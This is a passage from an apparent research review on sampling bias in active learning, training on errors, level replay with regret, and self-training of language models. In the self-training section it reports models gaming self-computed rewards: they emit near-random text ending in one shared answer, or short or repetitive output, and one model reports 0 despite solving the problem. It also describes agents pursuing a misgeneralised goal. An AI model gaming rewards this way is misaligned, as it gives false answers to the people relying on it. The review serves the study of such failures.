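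Mussmann and Liang tested this on artificial data with four clusters of points in a plane, two from each class, and a classifier that could draw only one straight line. The error rate has four local minima, and the line misclassifies a different cluster at each. The learner started with one labeled point from each class. Depending on which points these were, it ended with an error of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, while random sampling ended at about 20%. The learner can overlook even a large cluster, since in the worst case the line misclassifies the largest of the four.

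They then used 22 real datasets of 10,000 points each. On each one, they tested 13 sizes of random starting set, from 2 labels to all 7,000 training points, ten times each, for a total of 2,860 runs. Larger starting sets gave lower and more consistent final errors. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most starting sizes.

### When the bias helps

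Uncertainty sampling sometimes did well in the same experiments. With the luckiest starting labels, the learner in the artificial test reached half the error of random sampling. Some runs on real data also ended with lower error than a classifier trained on the full dataset. Mussmann and Liang cite a similar result from the 1994 paper that introduced the method. In six of its ten text categories, a classifier trained on 999 examples chosen by uncertainty scored higher on average than one trained on all 319,463.

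Uncertainty sampling can produce fewer errors than training on everything because minimizing logistic loss doesn't always minimize the error rate. A limited classifier trained on everything may make extra errors near the boundary to fit distant points better. Uncertainty sampling leaves out most of the distant points, which helps if the boundary is already in roughly the right place.

A modified version of the rule comes with a guarantee. In Raj and Bach's *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021), a linear classifier gives each sample a score s, whose sign is the prediction and whose size measures confidence. The learner asks for the label with probability

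1 / (1 + μ|s|)

where μ is a positive constant. With μ = 1, the probability is 1 at the boundary, 10% at a score of 9 and 1% at a score of 99. It never reaches zero, so a confident error always has some chance of being found.

The loss function also affects how much confident errors influence training. Raj and Bach use the squared hinge loss, under which a misclassified sample with a score of size s changes the parameters in proportion to 1 + s. With μ = 1, the learner requests its label with probability 1/(1 + s), so the average change is the same for all errors, however confident. In the earlier example with entropy weighting, by contrast, the confident error had about a sixth of the influence of the uncertain one.

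Raj and Bach prove that if some linear classifier separates the classes by a large enough margin, the expected error falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of samples the learner has seen, including those it did not ask about. If the labels are noisy, the error bound also includes a term that grows with the noise. The guarantee does not ensure that the learner finds the best available threshold in a case like the four groups, where no threshold fits the data.

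### Evidence from deep networks

The most reassuring results come from large text datasets. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019), Prabhu, Dognin and Singh ran more than 2,300 experiments on eight datasets with 120,000 to 3.6 million texts each. They compared FastText, a fast neural text classifier, with naive Bayes, an older statistical method. In most experiments, the learner selected the texts for which its predictions had the highest entropy.

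They found no evidence of class bias in the final selections. They measured class balance by the entropy of the labels, which is highest when every class is equally common. For a collection of Chinese news, the maximum was 1.61, and the final selections scored 1.59 with FastText and 1.57 with naive Bayes. Single batches were less balanced with naive Bayes, averaging 1.15 compared with 1.56 for FastText.

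The starting labels also made little difference to which texts FastText selected. On the datasets tested, 43% to 80% of the selected texts were the same for different random starting sets, while less than 4% would overlap by chance. The overlap was only slightly higher when the starting set stayed the same and only the randomness of training changed. With naive Bayes, the overlap between different starting sets ranged from 14% to 90%, so the starting set had a large effect on some datasets.

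This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not rule out missed clusters. The datasets had equal numbers of texts in every class, so there was no rare class to overlook. A selection can also be balanced between classes and still omit a cluster within one of them, such as the white dogs in a set with equal numbers of dogs and cats. In the main experiments, the learner eventually labelled about 10% or 20% of each dataset, which was always at least tens of thousands of texts.

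The results are less encouraging with small labeling budgets. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, warn that an active learner can become "confidently wrong" about samples it never asks about. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on eight text datasets with only 100 to 300 labels, the first 50 of which were for randomly chosen texts. Selecting the most uncertain texts sometimes produced extremely low scores, as it did on two of the datasets.

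Their alternative groups the texts by meaning, estimates the classifier's error in each group and allots more labels to groups with higher error. It then divides each group into one part per allotted label and requests a label for the most uncertain text in each part. This method beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons with BERT. But it estimates the errors from a separate set of 500 to 2,400 labelled texts, more than the 300 it uses for training. A team that had to pay for those labels as well might do better to train on some of them.

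### Asking about confident cases

The statistical remedies all label some samples that the current model is confident about. The simplest is a larger random starting set, which Mussmann and Liang recommend over the common practice of starting with one example per class. If a cluster contains 5% of the data, ten random labels miss it 60% of the time, and 59 labels give a 95% chance of including at least one example. A cluster with 0.1% of the data requires about 3,000 labels for the same chance, so a random start of modest size will probably include large clusters but miss rare ones.

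Another approach bases confidence on all the classifiers that are still plausible, rather than on the current best one. When the learner has labels only from groups 1 and 4, every threshold between those groups is still possible. These thresholds disagree about group 2, so the learner asks about it. Dasgupta describes a version for noisy data, which discards a classifier only when its error is clearly worse than the best one's. If all the remaining classifiers agree about a sample, the learner uses their prediction as the label. If that label is wrong, it adds the same error to every remaining classifier, so their ranking does not change. For most practical models, however, it is hard to keep track of all the plausible classifiers.

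Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use weights to correct the bias instead. For each new sample, their method works as follows:

1. It calculates a probability p of asking for the label, based on the sample and the labels so far.
2. It asks with probability p, and otherwise skips the sample.
3. It gives each labelled sample a weight of 1/p.
4. It chooses the classifier with the lowest total weighted loss.

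If the learner requests a sample's label with probability p and weights its loss ℓ by 1/p, the sample adds p × (1/p) × ℓ = ℓ on average, the same as if the learner had asked for every label. Prioritised replay uses the same idea to correct for how often it draws each transition. In active learning, p must stay above zero for any sample that could matter, because no weight can make up for a label the learner had no chance of requesting.

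Suppose 10,000 samples arrive from the four groups, and the learner always asks about group 3 but asks about the others only 10% of the time. On average it gets the following labels:

| Groups | Samples | Chance of asking | Labels | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 1 |

Without weights, the threshold w is wrong on 50 labels and w* is wrong on 250, so the learner still prefers w. With weights, the errors at w count as 500 and those at w* as 250, so the learner switches to w*, the better threshold. It has used 1,450 labels instead of 10,000. The minimum probability lets the learner find the errors in group 2, and the weights correct for how rarely it samples them.

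Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this works in general. A learner is consistent if, with unlimited data, it reaches the best classifier of the kind it can represent. For a finite set H of candidate classifiers and T samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated loss of every candidate is within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss, where p_min is the lowest probability of asking. This gap shrinks to zero as T grows, provided p_min is above zero.

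The drawback is that rarely sampled labels get large weights, which makes the estimates noisier. In the worst case, the guarantee allows for 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning needs, which is 200 times as many when the minimum probability is 10%. The experiments needed far fewer. One version, which sets p by how much the plausible classifiers disagree, learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as a classifier trained on every label, using less than a third of the labels. A simpler version with a minimum probability of 10% needed 65.6% of them. The learner can still miss a rare cluster for a long time. If ten of the 10,000 samples belong to a cluster and each has a 10% chance of being queried, the learner has a 35% chance of asking about none of them.

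Dasgupta and Hsu's hierarchical sampling relies on clusters instead of a boundary. It first arranges the unlabelled samples in a tree, with similar samples on the same branch. It then gets labels for random samples within each branch, splits branches with mixed labels and samples less often from those that look pure. In the example with four groups, the first split might separate groups 1 and 2 from groups 3 and 4. A tenth of the samples in the branch with groups 1 and 2 would have the label +, so 20 random labels from that branch would have an 88% chance of revealing group 2.

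If the tree can be divided into m nearly pure clusters, the method needs a number of labels roughly proportional to m. It never needs many more labels than supervised learning, but it needs far fewer only if the tree matches the classes. If the similarity measure uses only colour, white dogs end up on the same branch as white cats. Labelling random samples from that branch would show that it is mixed, but no further split would separate the dogs from the cats.

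Hierarchical sampling can also waste labels on noise. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters that each hold half the data. The minority label makes up 5% of the first cluster and 50% of the second, so the learner asks about the second ten times as often. If the labels in the second cluster are random, those questions achieve nothing, while a few more labels in the first might have shown how to split it perfectly. Random sampling would do better here.

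### Outliers and the hardest tasks

Two recent studies tested what happens when a learner asks for labels on the cases it is most uncertain about. In *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), Ayllon, Castellanos and Ríos-Vila trained models to convert images of sheet music into symbols. They started with models trained on computer-generated scores, chose between 10 and 100 real images to label, and fine-tuned the models on those images.

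Choosing the most uncertain images worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Choosing images near the 75th percentile of uncertainty worked better for images of a single line of music, as did choosing near the 25th for full pages. Ayllon and colleagues blame outliers, such as unusual or damaged images from which the model learns little about the rest. They did not test this explanation directly, and they selected images only once, so the study doesn't show whether the problem gets worse over several rounds.

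They also tried selecting the images on which the model made the most errors, which is possible only in an experiment where the answers are already known. With budgets of 10 to 50 images, the final error rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than when they selected the images with the lowest confidence. The images with the most errors were therefore not the most useful ones to label.

In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with 90,000 instructions from 1,691 tasks. An earlier method, ActiveIT, spends its whole budget on the tasks where the model is least confident. Arabelly and colleagues instead reserve about five examples for every task and divide the rest in inverse proportion to the model's confidence on each task. The table shows a 7B Llama 2 model's scores, in per cent, on MMLU,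 a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Selection | 20,000 labels | 30,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| Highest entropy | 43.8 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| Only the least confident tasks (ActiveIT) | 47.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Minimum for every task, rest by low confidence | 47.9 | 48.3 | 48.5 |

Selecting individual instructions by entropy was worse than random selection at every budget. ActiveIT did well at first but hardly improved with more labels, and random selection had caught up by 45,000. Of the four methods in the table, the one that sets a minimum for every task scored highest at each budget, close to the 48.9% the model reached with all 90,000 labels. But at 45,000 labels, a simpler version that ignores confidence and divides the budget roughly equally among tasks scored slightly higher, at 48.6%. On a second benchmark, no method was consistently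 best.

The minimum per task serves a similar purpose to the minimum probability in importance weighted active learning, although Arabelly and colleagues don't reweight the examples. It protects only tasks that people have identified and named, so the learner can still miss a cluster within a task. The confidence score is also biased against long answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets a far lower score than one of ten such tokens. This may partly explain why, on a second dataset, most of the budget went to open questions and brainstorming and little to classification.

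## Can training on its errors repair a system's weak spots?

An active learner selects samples before their labels are available, so it can't rank them by error, but a system with trusted labels can. The strongest argument for selecting by error is that it puts confident mistakes at the top of the ranking, whereas selecting by uncertainty puts them at the bottom. For example, if a classifier gives a picture of a white dog 99% for "cat" and 1% for "dog", its loss against the trusted label "dog" is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a picture on which it is split 50/50.

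### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used this idea to repair classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One of their tests was Waterbirds, an image set in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background usually predicts the type of bird. Only 1.2% of the training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier was 97.3% accurate on average but only 72.6% accurate on waterbirds on land, the group where it did worst. This second figure is its worst-group accuracy.

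Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train a first classifier in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these errors λ times and every other image once.
4. Train a second classifier on the new set.

The first classifier must stop training early, because it could eventually memorise the exceptions too and leave no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

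The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set, 16 times their share of the training data. These figures imply that the error set held about 5.5% of all training images. With λ = 50, for example, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% to about 14% of the training data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO, in the last column, uses a group label for every training sample and minimises the worst group's loss.

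| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The gains came at some cost in average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds.

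When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, to 86%. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups, not by finding especially instructive images.

How often the selection changed did matter. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the researchers collected a new error set every 50 passes, but 77.1% when they did so every 10 passes and 72.1% every 20. A related method that always focuses on the images with the highest current loss reached only 75.9%, and its selection alternated between the worst group and others. Liu and colleagues don't explain why a fixed set works better. One possibility is that a weak group drops out of a constantly updated selection as soon as it improves, and the classifier then starts to forget it.

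### Dependence on group labels

JTT needs no group labels for its training images, but Liu and colleagues used group labels on a separate validation set to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. About 120 labeled validation images were enough to choose the settings on Waterbirds, but someone still had to know that the background was misleading the classifier.

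In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on four datasets with deliberately misleading cues. Without group labels for validation, JTT clearly beat ordinary training only on simple images of digits. On chest X-rays, JTT scored 0.734 and ordinary training scored 0.740, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using validation labels for the misleading cue raised JTT's score to 0.791.

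Ordinary class labels may partly substitute for group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods helped with some kinds of subgroup problem but not others. Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst-performing class worked surprisingly well. This is less likely to help with a small blind spot inside a large class. If white dogs are 1% of all dogs, a classifier can get every one of them wrong and still score 99% on dogs.

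Later work also questioned JTT's assumption that a briefly trained classifier best identifies the weak groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) cites evidence that on CelebA and the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy falls sharply as ordinary training continues. It also reports that balancing the classes by repeating or upweighting samples can make worst-group accuracy collapse in long runs, probably because the model memorises the few rare samples. JTT repeats samples in a similar way, so it may carry the same risk.

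Newer methods have outperformed JTT. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 83.8% for JTT and about 91% for the best methods that use group labels only for validation.

### Wrong labels look like confident errors

The main objection to selecting by error is that mislabelled samples also have large losses. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a classifier that correctly gives 99% to "cat" has a loss of 4.6. It has the same loss if it mistakenly gives 99% to "cat" for a picture of a white dog. In both cases the classifier confidently disagrees with the label, so the loss can't be used to tell which is wrong.

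Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured how much wrong labels harm selection by loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. At each step, the system drew a large random batch and trained on the 10% of images with the highest loss. With clean labels, this reached a final accuracy of 90%, against 87% for uniform sampling. After the researchers randomly changed 10% of the labels, selection by loss reached only 28%, against 85% for uniform sampling.

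JTT is also vulnerable to wrong labels. By a rough calculation, mislabeling 10% of the Waterbirds training images would add nearly 10% of the images to JTT's error set, which originally held 5.5% of them. The share of waterbirds on land in that set would fall from 19% to about 7%. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) reports that JTT did worse than ordinary training as label noise increased.

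More recent methods have the same weakness. Jo and colleagues tested AFR, which retrains only the last layer of a classifier and gives more weight to samples with high loss. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9%, little better than chance. Group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it had the correct group for every training image.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) repeats the samples a model is unsure about instead of those it gets wrong. This leaves out many mislabelled samples, but it would also leave out a white dog that the model confidently calls a cat.

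Jo and colleagues avoid both scores. Their method compares each training image with a small reference set that has trusted labels and group labels, and gives more weight to images that resemble the rare groups. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. With 30% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was still 85.3%. But this method also requires people to know in advance which groups are at risk.

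### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues propose a solution that needs no group labels. They train a second, usually smaller model on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that they set aside beforehand. A sample's reducible holdout loss is

loss under the current model − loss under the held-out model

The held-out model has never trained on the sample, so its loss estimates how much error would remain after learning from other data. If other data make the label predictable, the held-out model's loss is low and the current model has something to learn. If the label is wrong, both models have a high loss and the difference between their losses is small.

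The researchers compute the held-out model's loss on every training sample once, before the main training starts. At each step, the system draws a large random batch, calculates each sample's current loss, subtracts its stored loss and trains on the 10% with the largest differences.

Here is an example with four pictures, all labelled "dog".

| Picture | Current model: probability of "dog" | Current loss | Held-out model: probability of "dog" | Held-out loss | Reducible loss |
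|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 1% | 4.61 | 75% | 0.29 | 4.32 |
| Cat with the wrong label | 1% | 4.61 | 3% | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| Black dog, already learned | 95% | 0.05 | 75% | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| White dog, when the held-out data has none | 1% | 4.61 | 1% | 4.61 | 0 |

Ranking by current loss alone would tie the correctly labelled white dog with the mislabelled cat. Subtracting the held-out model's loss puts the white dog well ahead. The black dog scores below zero because the current model already does better on it than the held-out model does.

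The last row shows how the method can fail. If the held-out data contains no white dogs, the second model may learn the same shortcut as the first, and the system will then mistake its own confident error for a wrong label. Mindermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour or neglect minority groups. In one test, 80% of the images came from 20 of 100 classes, and the method selected slightly fewer images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did. They suggest a deliberately balanced held-out set might correct this, but they did not test it.

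With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the method reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for uniform sampling. On Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million web images with many wrong labels, it needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy uniform sampling reached in 50. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling, even though the held-out model was only 62% accurate.

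Later tests were less favourable. *No Train No Gain* (2023) trained language models for a fixed amount of computing time. After 24 hours, the loss on new text (lower is better) was 2.16 with the method and 2.10 with ordinary training. In a 12-hour test that did not count the time spent selecting samples, the method did slightly better, at 2.19 against 2.21. In image experiments, *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) found that accuracy with the method rose quickly in the first few passes but levelled off below that of other selection methods.

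*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) does without a second model. It estimates the effect of held-out data by giving the language model examples as context instead of training on them. The two losses then come from the same model, so they are presumably more likely to share a blind spot.

### Selecting by improvement

Another way to separate learnable errors from the rest is to see which ones are shrinking. Curious agents that earn a bonus for learning progress do this, and Chandhok, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Matters*, apply a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. Their method, PROGRESS, sorts unlabelled pairs of images and questions into clusters, which serve as rough categories of skill. After a warm-up phase, it calculates the relative improvement for each skill k:

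Δₖ = (current accuracy − earlier accuracy) / earlier accuracy

It then draws samples from skill k with probability proportional to exp(Δₖ/τ) and requests trusted answers only for those samples. A small τ concentrates training on the skills improving fastest.

Suppose accuracy on one skill rises from 20% to 30%, accuracy on another rises from 80% to 90%, and a third stays at 10%. Their relative improvements are 0.5, 0.125 and 0. At τ = 1, the setting that worked best, the method would choose them 44%, 30% and 26% of the time, so it only mildly favours the skill with the largest relative improvement.

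Chandhok and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, using a 7B model and a fifth of the training data. Scores are averages over 14 benchmarks, given as percentages of the model's score after training on all the data.

| Skills selected | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy (hardest) | 88.5 |
| Middling accuracy | 91.1 |
| Highest accuracy (easiest) | 92.3 |
| Random selection | 96.8 |
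| Largest relative improvement | 98.8 |

Selecting the skills with the most errors gave the worst result. Selecting skills of medium difficulty also did badly here, although it often helps in reinforcement learning. A model that trains directly on correct answers doesn't need a mix of successes and failures, so it can learn from any question it gets wrong. All three accuracy-based rules also concentrate on a limited set of skills, and this loss of variety probably explains much of their poor performance. PROGRESS also fell, to 92.8, at τ = 0.3, a setting that would give the fastest-improving skill in the example 68% of the samples.

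A skill that the model always gets wrong shows no improvement, so this rule gives it the same priority as a skill the model has mastered. The model can still learn it later, because every skill keeps some chance of being selected. In one run, the model practised counting objects early on without improving, switched to recognising scenes, and then made progress when it returned to counting.

### From error to regret

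For an agent that learns by acting, a similar choice arises over which situations to practise in. Many training games generate their levels automatically, so there are far more than an agent could ever play. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, keep a list of levels the agent has already played and give each one a score, the average size of the agent's prediction errors on its latest attempt. These errors combine the temporal-difference errors over many steps. Before each new attempt, the system either generates a new level or returns to an old one, which it chooses with probability

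(1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

The first part of a level's sampling probability depends on its rank by score. With three levels and the simplest setting, this part gives probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. The second part favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time. The agent plays the chosen level again and collects new experience, rather than reusing old experience from a replay buffer. Compared with uniform sampling, the method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games.

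An agent that fails a level every time soon learns to expect failure, so its prediction error falls towards zero even though it is still failing. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage because it postpones levels that are still too hard. But it can also hide a level on which the agent could easily do better.

Regret measures that gap directly:

regret = best achievable return on the level − the agent's return

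Return means total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the best possible return is 1 and the agent both expects and gets 0, its prediction error is 0 but its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, is 1. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connects level replay to regret and modifies the replay method to provide a robustness guarantee at equilibrium, when neither the agent nor the selection of levels can improve further.

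### Rare levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used regret to tackle a blind spot called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In their example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". The two goals lead to different behaviour only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

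If these distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore settle on the wrong goal. Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level. An adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would choose ones with the cheese away from the corner, on which this mouse may lose nearly all the available return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the minimax regret optimum is also within 0.01 of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

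They tested this in three games, where distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the generated levels. The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels at which an agent trained on randomly sampled levels learned the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Misleading goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
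| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The researchers compared random sampling with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. One was a version of prioritised level replay that trains only on stored levels and uses new ones to estimate regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it trains on. In nearly every setup, both methods selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of the two methods learned the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of those generated, while random sampling needed 10%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three games even at 0.001%.

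Exact regret requires the best possible return on each level, which the researchers could compute for their small mazes. Normally a system has to estimate that return, for example from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling with this estimate, which missed a failure that the agent had never avoided. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 because it wastes time on keys. If it scores 1 again, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels. The replacement it proposes did better in its experiments.

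Even exact regret doesn't help with levels the system never encounters. If 0.001% of generated levels are distinguishing, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. When there were none, level replay had nothing to amplify, and ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal only if its random changes could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. If the mouse were rewarded for going to the corner wherever the cheese was, it would have no regret, and its mistake would go undetected. Training on errors can therefore repair a weak spot only if the failing case occurs among the candidates and something other than the learner detects the error.

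## What happens when the system also supplies its own labels?

The repairs in the previous section needed a trusted label or reward to show that the model was wrong. If a model that labels its own training data mistakes a white dog for a cat, it labels the dog "cat". If it gives "cat" a probability of 90%, a trusted label of "dog" would pull its output towards "dog" with a strength of 0.9, while its own label pulls the output towards "cat" with a strength of 0.1. That pull is weak, but it recurs on every pass through the data and nothing opposes it, so the probability the model gives to "cat" keeps rising.

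By 2020, researchers were calling this problem confirmation bias. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that repeatedly train on their own predictions.

The usual defence against wrong pseudo-labels is to keep only the confident ones. Suppose a teacher model labels 1,000 texts and gets 900 right, including 588 of the 600 it is most confident about. Keeping only those 600 cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the teacher was confident about all 12 of the wrong labels that remain.

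Some methods then give confident labels extra weight. Mukherjee and Awadallah favour easy texts and also multiply the loss on each pseudo-labelled text by ln(1/v), where v is the variance of the teacher's predictions over repeated runs. A text with a variance of 0.01 gets twice the weight of one with a variance of 0.1. This helps if steady predictions are usually right, but it also gives more weight to confident errors.

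### Rewarding agreement

Language models can train in the same way through reinforcement learning that rewards each rollout whose answer matches the majority vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* on a 7B Qwen model, sampling 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step. They trained the model separately on three sets of maths problems and evaluated it on competition problems outside those sets.

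Training on the votes worked surprisingly well at first. The model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level on all three sets, and on two of them it matched the peak accuracy of training with the true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at around 75% of what training with the true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH set when training went on for more than two passes through the data.

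The reward the model gave itself jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. It then wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because the model's answers to a problem always match each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B model that could still solve science problems but had learned not to report the results, after 846 training steps in which it was rewarded by majority vote. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also solved a problem about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

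### How voting sharpens an answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what the votes do to a single problem. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the current one. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, a fully optimised update changes it to

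p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). This multiplier doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one at 30%, and the remaining 30% is spread over other answers. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 2.72.

| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
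|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 100%, assuming that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. The second assumption matters because a real training step covers only part of that distance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result for the model's most likely answer.

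The proof also measures the penalty from the latest model at each round. If the penalty always referred to the original model, a fixed reward would multiply the original odds only once, and the wrong answer in the table would stop at 64%. In practice, this would do little to limit the wrong answer, because Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the multiplier e^1000.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start had between 7% and 15% of the rollouts. It remained the most common throughout training and had more than 98% after 50 steps.

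The majority answer is less stable in smaller groups. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the right answer wins a vote among eight rollouts 17% of the time and ties another 23%. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that the same response can therefore earn a reward in one group and a penalty in another. Its method draws extra rollouts, regroups them in up to 10,000 ways and averages the resulting rewards. This makes the rewards depend less on chance, but a correct answer that usually loses the vote will still earn a lower average reward than the wrong answer that beats it.

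### Rise, then fall

He and colleagues then compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own behaviour, by training a 1.7B Qwen model on the DAPO problems. All five first raised accuracy and then lowered it, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
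| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability | Repetitive text |

The model can increase the probability reward by writing less, because the reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes the bias toward short outputs, but the model can then increase its reward by repeating predictable phrases, which lowers its average entropy.

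He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The starting model mattered more. A Llama base model failed within 40 steps and a Qwen base model within 200, while a Qwen model that had already trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout the test.

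They suggest predicting how much a model would gain from training with true rewards by counting the steps before it collapses. Across seven models, the step count correlated strongly with the gain, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test as they define it needs correct answers, although they say it doesn't. They define collapse as the point where reward accuracy drops below 1%, and they calculate reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with the correct answers.

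To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, not majority votes. The model's top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

### When wrong votes still help

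If self-training mostly strengthens existing answers, it is unclear why accuracy on new problems rises at all. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. This evidence is narrow, because the model had also learned to solve those two problems when it trained on them alone, and its confidence already favoured the right answers.

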